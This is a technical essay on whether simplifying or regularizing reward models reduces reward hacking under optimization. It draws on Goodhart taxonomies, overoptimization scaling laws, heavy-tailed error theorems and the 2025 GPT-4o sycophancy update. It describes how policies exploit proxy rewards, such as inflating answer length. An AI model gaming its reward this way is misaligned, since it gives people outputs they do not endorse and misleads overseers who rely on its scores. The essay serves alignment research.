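# Does regularizing reward models toward simplicity help or hurt under optimization?

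## How reward models are trained, optimized and exploited

A reward model is a neural network that stands in for human judgement by giving a numerical score to the output of another AI system, called the policy. People compare a limited number of outputs, and the network learns to predict which ones they choose. Developers then use its scores to train the policy, or to pick the best of several outputs, far more often than they could consult a person. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

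A reward model's scores only approximate what people want, and hard optimization exposes where the approximation is bad. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the designers would not endorse. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards, but offline benchmarks looked good and test users liked the new version.

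Regularization is any change to training that favours some reward functions over others that fit the data equally well, usually the simpler ones. This could make a reward model harder to exploit, because a flexible network can fit accidents in its data, such as labelling mistakes, and each one it fits is an error the policy can exploit. But it could also hurt, because what people value is complicated and a simple function has to leave some of it out. The policy then gets no reward for preserving what was left out.

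Scott Garrabrant wrote one classification of how proxies fail and co-wrote another, and the two differ on whether simplicity helps. His post *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends regularization against the failures that appear at extreme scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) attributes failures of the same type to "overly parsimonious models".

### Learning a score from comparisons

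Most reward models learn from pairwise choices, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labelers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. The judgements are noisy. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a sample of the task.

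The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response A to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, A), and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a pair in which the person chose A, the loss is

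loss = −log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

averaged over the dataset. A tie costs 0.69, a two-point lead for the right response costs 0.13, and a two-point lead for the wrong one costs 2.13.

Comparisons cannot fix the absolute level of the scores, because only differences enter the loss (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers choose the zero themselves. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. If every label on a pair agrees, training can always lower the loss a little more by driving the two scores further apart, which is one reason to penalize large scores.

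Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a "head" that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the head takes a weighted sum of them. If the features stayed fixed, training the head would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared. But training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change too.

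The network learns some shortcut features, which are properties that predict preferences in the training data but aren't what people value. Length is the standard example. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

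### Two ways to optimize against the score

Best-of-n is the simpler method: draw n responses from the policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters do not change, but the responses that come out follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far it lies from the old one. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average over new responses of log(new probability / old probability), in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* offers an intuition. Suppose someone keeps sampling until a response lands in some chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the log of the chance of landing there, so insisting on a one-in-a-thousand response costs 6.9 nats. Best-of-n does something close to taking the top 1/n of the distribution, and the standard formula is

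KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10 this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats, and for n = 1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats. Best-of-n is a mild form of optimization, because using a hundred times as many samples adds only about 4.5 nats, and reaching 10 nats requires about 60,000 samples per prompt.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound and gives a case where it fails badly. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one. Long free-form answers should meet that condition, but answers to yes-or-no questions will not.

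Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes the policy itself, step by step, toward higher scores. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and maximize

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty appears in early work on language models such as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as typical of RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

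The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a response scores β points above another, its probability relative to the other's therefore grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Only the ratio of score to penalty strength matters, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

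In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

### Measuring the damage with a gold reward

Detecting exploitation requires knowing the true quality of the responses. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the summaries with human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse while the reward model's predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the predictions became negatively correlated with human preference.

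Human labels are too expensive for many such curves, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy model learned from those labels. The experimenters optimized against the proxy alone, then scored the resulting responses with both models. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, a tenth of which served as a test set. The response it scored higher was always labelled as the better one, so the labels contained no random mistakes. This difference from human data matters here because one purpose of regularization is to guard against noisy labels.

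As KL divergence increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises at first, peaks, and then falls. Optimization past that peak is called overoptimization.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy is the wrong target. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the same law. Their view is more useful for the question of simplicity, because the policy may generalize well while the reward model does not. The reward model learns from one set of responses, but during optimization it has to score another, the policy-induced distribution. Regularization could plausibly help it do that, but a better result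 on ordinary test data would not prove that it had.

The gold curve shows how high the gold reward peaks, at what KL divergence it peaks, and how steeply it falls afterwards. A reward model fails gracefully if the gold reward levels off or declines slowly as optimization continues, and perversely if it drops steeply or without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Which law holds depends on how often very large errors occur.

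A regularizer can improve one of these quantities and worsen another. For example, one reward model's gold curve might peak at 1.0 and fall to −2 by 20 nats, while another's peaks at 0.7 and is still at 0.6 there. A developer who can find the peak and stop should choose the first. But nobody has a gold reward to watch in real training, and a developer who may overshoot the peak is safer with the second.

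### Four ways a proxy breaks

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into four effects. MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, illustrates each effect in its 2018 announcement, *New paper*, using height as a proxy for basketball skill.

In the regressional effect, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. A random seven-foot man is probably a worse basketball player than his height suggests, though still a better bet than a short one. In the extremal effect, very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The causal effect arises when someone changes a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, as when a person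 takes up basketball in order to grow taller. The adversarial effect requires a second party with its own aims, such as an aspiring player who lies about his height.

Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to reward models. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. It does fall, and they attribute this mainly to extremal failure. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far past the point where extra length helps. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that their results might not extend to stronger ones.

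Under the extremal effect, simplicity can hurt or help. Manheim and Garrabrant describe one form of the effect as underfitting. Someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the observed range, and selection then moves to a range where those terms dominate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, proves a theorem for the most extreme case, where a proxy rewards some of the attributes people care about and omits others. If all the attributes compete for the same resources, optimization that converges drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. But in the example above, length is a feature the reward model should not use, and a model that ignored it would fail less.

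### Four meanings of "simpler"

Developers can simplify a reward model in at least four ways. They can build it with fewer parameters, which narrows the range of functions it can represent (its capacity). They can keep its size but penalize large weights or scores. They can compress its internal representation of a response so that only part of the information reaches the score. Or they can reduce the number of features the score depends on, for example by removing the influence of length.

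The four need not go together, though the word "compression" makes them easy to confuse. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that reward hacking comes from compressing rich human aims into a simple score, which gives very different responses the same reward. On their account, the traits that survive this compression tend to be superficial, such as wordiness and deference. This is a framework rather than a measurement, and it doesn't rule out a compression that discards the wordiness and keeps the substance.

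Parameter count is a poor guide to how simple the learned function is. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains why using polynomials. A fifteenth-degree polynomial can fit almost any set of points. With a penalty that grows with the degree of each term, the fit uses high-degree terms only when the data require them, so points that lie on a line produce a line. In Wilson's tests, this penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized fifteenth-degree polynomial, on small and large datasets. These results support preferring simple solutions without ruling out complex ones.

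Pretraining gives large language models a similar preference. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) fine-tuned pretrained models by adjusting only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection mapped to changes in all the weights. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, about 200 numbers achieved 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning at judging whether two sentences meant the same. The smaller BERT-Base needed about 1,600, and across many models the larger ones tended to need fewer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that the bias toward simple fits strengthens with size. However, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that too strong a preference for simplicity makes complex functions hard to find.

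None of these experiments involved reward models, but they give a reason not to infer the complexity of a learned reward from the size of the model. If a small reward model is easier to exploit than a large one, that counts against having few parameters, but it does not show that the large model learned a more complicated reward.

### Changing the reward or restraining the policy

A KL penalty, early stopping and a small n in best-of-n sampling limit how far the policy moves along the gold reward curve without changing the reward model. Regularizing the reward model is an attempt to change the curve. Garrabrant's advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is mostly to limit optimization, since he explains it as choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leaves familiar territory. This makes his two answers easier to reconcile.

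Gao and colleagues found that stronger KL penalties made the gold reward settle earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping training sooner. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. Lambert's textbook, by contrast, states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but it cites no measurement for this.

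The two kinds of intervention can also be mistaken for each other. A regularizer that halves every score leaves the rankings unchanged, so best-of-n picks the same responses. Under reinforcement learning with a fixed KL coefficient β, the same change doubles the KL penalty relative to the reward, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy and the reward model looks more robust than it is. Comparing gold rewards at equal KL divergence, within one optimization method, mostly corrects for this.

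## Why some reward errors do limited damage and others do not

A simple reward model makes different mistakes from a flexible one, and optimization magnifies some mistakes far more than others. Suppose, for example, that the value of an answer depends only on its length L and equals L − L²/20, where the first term represents information and the second the reader's time. Value peaks at 5 when L = 10, returns to 0 at L = 20 and falls to −40 at L = 40. The preference data cover only lengths from 0 to 5, where longer answers are always better.

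A straight line fitted to evenly spread data in that range has a slope of 0.75. It ranks every pair of answers in the range correctly, and its correlation with true value there is 0.996. The curve 8(1 − e^(−L/8)) also ranks every pair correctly, but it levels off. The two rewards differ greatly only outside the data:

| Length | True value | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.7 |
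| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 | 7.3 |
| 40 | −40 | 30 | 7.9 |

A flexible reward could fit the data just as closely up to L = 5 and take any values beyond it. It could climb, fall sharply, or spike at a single length. All of these fit the data, so which one training produces depends on the regularization.

### Independent noise costs a share of the gain

The mildest kind of error is random noise that has nothing to do with the quality of the response. Call the gold reward X and the noise Z, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Gao and colleagues prove that if X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then

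expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where each gain is the distance above the average. The formula also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal but stays within narrow limits. With Var(X) = 1, noise of variance 1 means that half of the proxy gain is real. Cutting the noise variance to 0.25 raises the share to 0.8. The share is always positive, which is why such noise alone never makes the gold reward fall.

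The jump from 0.5 to 0.8 somewhat overstates the benefit, because a noisier proxy also produces higher top scores. A fairer comparison uses the same number of draws for both. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gold gain of 2.3 when the noise variance is 1 and 2.9 when it is 0.25.

Regularization reduces this kind of error by making each part of the fitted function depend on more of the data. In least-squares regression, the average variance that label noise adds to the fitted values is the noise variance times the number of parameters, divided by the number of examples. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.02 for a straight line (two parameters) and 0.20 for a polynomial with 20 parameters. The line also can't fit the bend in the true curve, but this adds an average squared error of only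 0.009 between lengths 0 and 5. The simple reward is therefore much more accurate while the policy stays inside the data.

This result is a theorem about regression. Extending it to neural reward models is a loose inference, because their parameter count is a poor guide to how flexible the learned function is. Noise of this kind also can't explain the fall in gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The errors there either had a different distribution or weren't independent of quality.

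### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso study the first possibility in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t above zero, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if a policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some other policy reaches the target within the budget.

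The proof moves a small amount of probability onto the responses with the largest errors. Suppose that under the starting policy an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a hundred responses raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15 nats. Errors above 100,000 need to occur only once in 10,000 responses to add the same 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. If the probability of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

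When true value is light-tailed, a policy like this is hardly better than the one it started from, because a KL divergence close to zero cannot change average true value by much. Proxy reward goes to infinity while true value stays where it was, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof doesn't require errors to be independent of value. For light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the KL penalty eventually makes true value as large as one likes, provided that error and value are independent and value has no upper limit.

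The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase reward and KL divergence together, in which case true value might also rise. Any reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophe, but the limit can itself misstate what people want. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designers clip its rewards, it has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

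Real reward models look light-tailed so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but a smaller model's were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so there may be others that raise the score more for the same divergence.

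*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers therefore created heavy tails artificially by raising the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores with a KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. When they replaced the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of any one response more heavily, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off.

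The two sets of scores in this experiment agree on every comparison, so they have the same accuracy and best-of-n picks the same response with either set. It therefore seems that a regularizer that limits extreme scores could make reinforcement learning safer without making the reward model more accurate. Reducing the number of parameters may not have this effect, since the straight line in the length example has only two parameters but no upper limit.

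### Errors that depend on quality

Overoptimization hurt in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which is surprising if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the errors depend on the quality of the response, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than open ones.

Even a slight dependence between a reward model's error and true value can erase the gains from optimization. Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds normal error with variance 4 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none of the distributions is heavy-tailed. Yet as the cut-off for acceptance rises, the average value of the accepted responses falls back to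 zero, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar case, in which answers are either right or wrong and both kinds have normally distributed scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then declines. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

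n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

n* is the point where the best wrong answer's score overtakes the best right answer's, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. A regularizer that narrowed the spread of wrong answers' scores could therefore greatly delay the decline in accuracy, but shrinking every score by the same factor would leave n* unchanged.

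Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that when true value has an upper limit, the outcome of best-of-n depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are normal and independent, value approaches its maximum as the number of samples grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, value settles on a plateau above the average of a random response. If they are heavy-tailed, value eventually returns to that average. If they are normal but largest for bad responses, value can end up below it. In one simulation of this last case, the reward model failed even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

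One experiment tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all of which involved writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than the pool as a whole. Three models, including one with 340 billion parameters, became less accurate on code as soon as they had more than one response to choose from. So this failure is uncommon, at least in small searches. Larger searches could reveal more of it, since a defect in the top thousandth of scores has little effect until there are around 1,000 responses per prompt.

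The length example also has errors that depend on quality, and there the damage has no limit. Suppose the starting policy's lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean 2, so that 92% of its answers fall inside the data. When the proxy is the straight line, the best policy under a KL penalty also has exponentially distributed lengths, with a larger mean, which makes the whole curve easy to calculate:

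| Penalty strength β | Average length | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 10 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1.667 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 | −20 |

At β = 1.5 the average length becomes infinite. This perverse overoptimization is caused by a proxy that has light-tailed scores and ranks every pair in its data correctly. The error (the score minus the true value) is heavy-tailed because it grows with the square of the length. The true value has an equally heavy tail in the opposite direction, so the two tails cancel when added to give the score. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it unusual. They could measure only scores, and light-tailed scores don't establish that the errors are light-tailed.

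The levelling curve does much better under the same penalty. At β = 1, where the straight line has no finite solution, the policy's most common length is 5.5. It rises to 11 at β = 0.5 and 17 at β = 0.25, so a developer who weakens the penalty too far gets a gradual decline instead of unbounded length. But the levelling doesn't help best-of-n, which picks the longest answer every time under either reward because both rank longer answers higher.

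### Leaving out something people value

The straight line fails because it rewards information but omits the reader's time. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* goes further than the one described earlier by showing when such omissions leave people worse off overall.

The theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, and it has two further conditions. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, fully optimizing the proxy drives utility below any chosen level, regardless of the optimizer or which attributes the proxy includes. The first condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy for which this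 doesn't happen. Diminishing returns, along with some technical assumptions, guarantee the first condition.

The paper illustrates this with a content recommender that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers reward only the first two, which are the easiest to measure. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes they reward.

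Both conditions hold in the length example if the attributes are information and the reader's time. Capping answers at 20 units would limit the damage, because the reader's time could then fall only so far and true value would never drop below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* proves that two other remedies work within its model. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant while optimizing the others. The other is to regularly update the proxy to reward whatever people currently care about most, provided the optimizer moves slowly and doesn't waste resources.

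The effect of dropping a feature to simplify a reward therefore depends on what the feature was doing. The theorem concerns attributes that people value and that compete with the rewarded ones, so it gives no reason to keep a feature that people don't value. It also doesn't imply that dropping more features is always worse. A reward that ignored length would give the policy no incentive to change length, and true value would stay at 1.6. The harmful simplification keeps the benefit of length but drops its drawback. This is an inference from the example, but it suggests checking whether any method that removes features also removes whatever limited the optimization of the remaining ones.

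### Why a close fit does not guarantee a good policy

Regret is the best value a policy could have achieved minus the value it did achieve. The straight line makes no ranking errors on its data, yet a policy that follows it to L = 40 has a regret of 45. More test data from the same range would not reveal the problem.

Regret can be large even when the error affects only a single state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a terminal goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a long time in an unrewarding state. On the way it passes an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the terminal one. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20. Staying there forever gives more proxy reward per step than reaching the terminal goal and waiting, so an agent that optimizes the proxy never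 moves on. The paper proves that in this setting even a slight error of this type leads to severe misalignment.

A good fit does guarantee something if the policy stays close to where it started. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. Then

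true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Here χ² also measures how far the policy has moved, as the average squared proportional change in probability over the starting policy's behaviour. For best-of-n it is about n/2. If r = 0.9 and proxy scores are normally distributed, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.8 for n = 10. The bound falls to −0.6 for n = 100 and −6.7 for n = 1,000. When the bound is negative, the formula no longer guarantees a gain, but the true gain may still be positive. Raising r to 0.95 lifts the bound for n = 100 to 0.3, so a better fit extends the range of n for which a gain is guaranteed, but not very far.

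The bound applies only to behaviour that the starting policy already produces with some probability. For other behaviour, the correlation does not constrain the true reward. Coverage matters particularly for learned rewards. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues for rewards that are linear in known features. In that setting, the standard Bradley–Terry fit converges on the right reward as the data grow, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version, which lowers the reward for poorly covered responses, succeeds if the data cover the right responses.

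### No simplification is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Under the paper's definition, a simplification of a reward may turn a strict preference between policies into a tie, but it may not reverse a preference or break a tie.

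They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. Rewarding only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on this proxy has a lower true value. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because the proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone. Their rule of thumb is that the omitted details must together matter less than any single detail that remains.

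These safe cases exist because the robot chooses from a finite list of plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner for any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, though not always one that counts as a simplification. But if policies may also choose at random, with any probabilities, the safe cases disappear, and two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, and two such sums that never rank policies in opposite orders must have the same weights up to scale.

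The length example shows how randomness creates the conflict. For fixed lengths up to 10, the straight line and the true value both increase with length. But suppose one policy always writes 4 units and another flips a coin between 0 and 10. The straight line scores the coin flip higher, 3.75 to 3, even though its true value is lower, 2.5 to 3.2.

Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict. It counts even a tiny reversal between two policies that training would never visit, and a hackable reward may not lead to any hacking in practice. Language models choose their words at random, so practically every learned reward is hackable by this standard, whether simple or complex. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either kind. The damage depends on how large the reversals are and whether optimization finds them.

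### What simplification trades

Regularization removes accidental error, which varies with the particular labels in the training set, but it can add systematic error, which the same simplification would reproduce on any similar dataset. Suppose the policy becomes able to write longer answers and always chooses the length with the highest reward. With the straight-line reward, it always writes the longest answer it can. Suppose also that the flexible reward is equally likely to turn up or down beyond L = 5. If it turns down, the policy stops at 5 and gets a value of 3.75. If it turns up, the policy again writes the longest answer it can.

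| Longest possible answer | True value with the straight line | Average true value with the flexible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 40 | −40 | −18.1 |

The simple reward is better under mild optimization because it correctly extends a trend that continues for a while. Past L = 15 it becomes worse on average, since its error always points in the same direction and optimization always moves the policy that way. The equal chance is an assumption that favors the flexible reward. A flexible reward with many accidental spikes would do worse, because optimization finds the highest spike wherever it is. Accidental error can therefore be harmful too, and the noise formula limits the damage only when the error is independent of quality and has light tails.

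The levelling curve avoids most of this loss when there is a KL penalty, and it is no more complicated than the line in any obvious sense. With the starting score set to zero and the curve's initial slope set to 1, each has one adjustable number. The two rest on different assumptions about lengths nobody has labelled. The theorems explain why the choice of assumption matters so much under strong optimization, but only experiments on trained reward models can show which assumption a given regularizer builds into a neural network.

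## Reward model size and the amount of preference data

The most direct way to simplify a reward model is to give it fewer parameters. Gao and colleagues systematically measured the effect of reward model size in 2022 and found that larger models overoptimized less. This is the opposite of what we would expect if extra capacity mainly let a model fit more chance patterns in its data.

In their main experiment, they varied only the size of the proxy. The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters, and they trained every proxy on the same 90,000 comparisons. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, or more than 30,000 parameters per comparison, which is far too many by the usual account of overfitting.

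### Two laws for the gold reward

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R then follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each curve. α governs how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Gao and colleagues read β mostly as extremal failure, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward as the cost of regressional failure.

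"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" based its best-of-n formula on results for up to 1,000 samples, and the formula then predicted the results for 60,000 samples well. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives tested in the paper extrapolated worse.

Under the best-of-n law, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero. That happens at d = α/2β, and putting this value back into the law gives a height of α²/4β. Halving β while α stays the same therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. With invented numbers:

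| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 1 |
| β | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| d at the peak | 2 | 4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 nats | 16 nats |
| Samples needed to reach it | about 150 | about 24 million |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1 | 2 |
| Gold reward at 16 nats | 0 | 2 |

At 16 nats, model A has lost everything it gained, while model B has just peaked. Best-of-n needs 24 million samples per prompt to reach that point, and nobody draws that many, so in practice it would never overoptimize model B.

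Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive. Its law peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd. If α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, so only β varied with size. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with size. Larger proxies gave a higher, later peak and a slower decline after it.

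A larger reward model delays the fall in gold reward and makes it less steep. But with any positive β, the gold reward still eventually falls without limit in both formulas as d grows. If these laws hold, a policy that moved far enough would end up with a lower gold reward than it started with, even with a large reward model.

### A threshold of about 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Repeating the data did not help. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the test loss to 0.686, just below the 0.693 that random guessing would give, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. Repeating the data also did not improve the gold reward after optimization, while new data improved it substantially.

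Above the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all proxy sizes, though one might expect large proxies to need more data to become useful if overfitting were the main danger. Gao and colleagues add that the similar threshold contradicts some other internal OpenAI results, so it may be specific to their setup.

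They also conjectured that two reward models with equal test loss would be equally robust, regardless of the combination of model size and data that produced that loss. They compared test loss with the gold reward at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. If the conjecture held generally, a regularizer would help only to the extent that it lowered test loss, and developers could judge it by that loss without optimizing against the reward model.

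Another way to use more data is to collect it in rounds, training a new reward model on the policy's latest responses each time. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they calculated from their reinforcement learning law that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would raise the final gold reward by βd log k, assuming α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up. The benefit is proportional to β, so it should be largest for the reward models that overoptimize most, which were the small ones in their experiments.

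### How much a policy can gain from a given number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found a clean pattern for reward model size but a messier one for data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues provided a law for the data. It sets a ceiling on the average gold reward that any policy can gain over its starting point:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold rewards across responses, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible responses that suitably answer a given prompt. Up to constants, the gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

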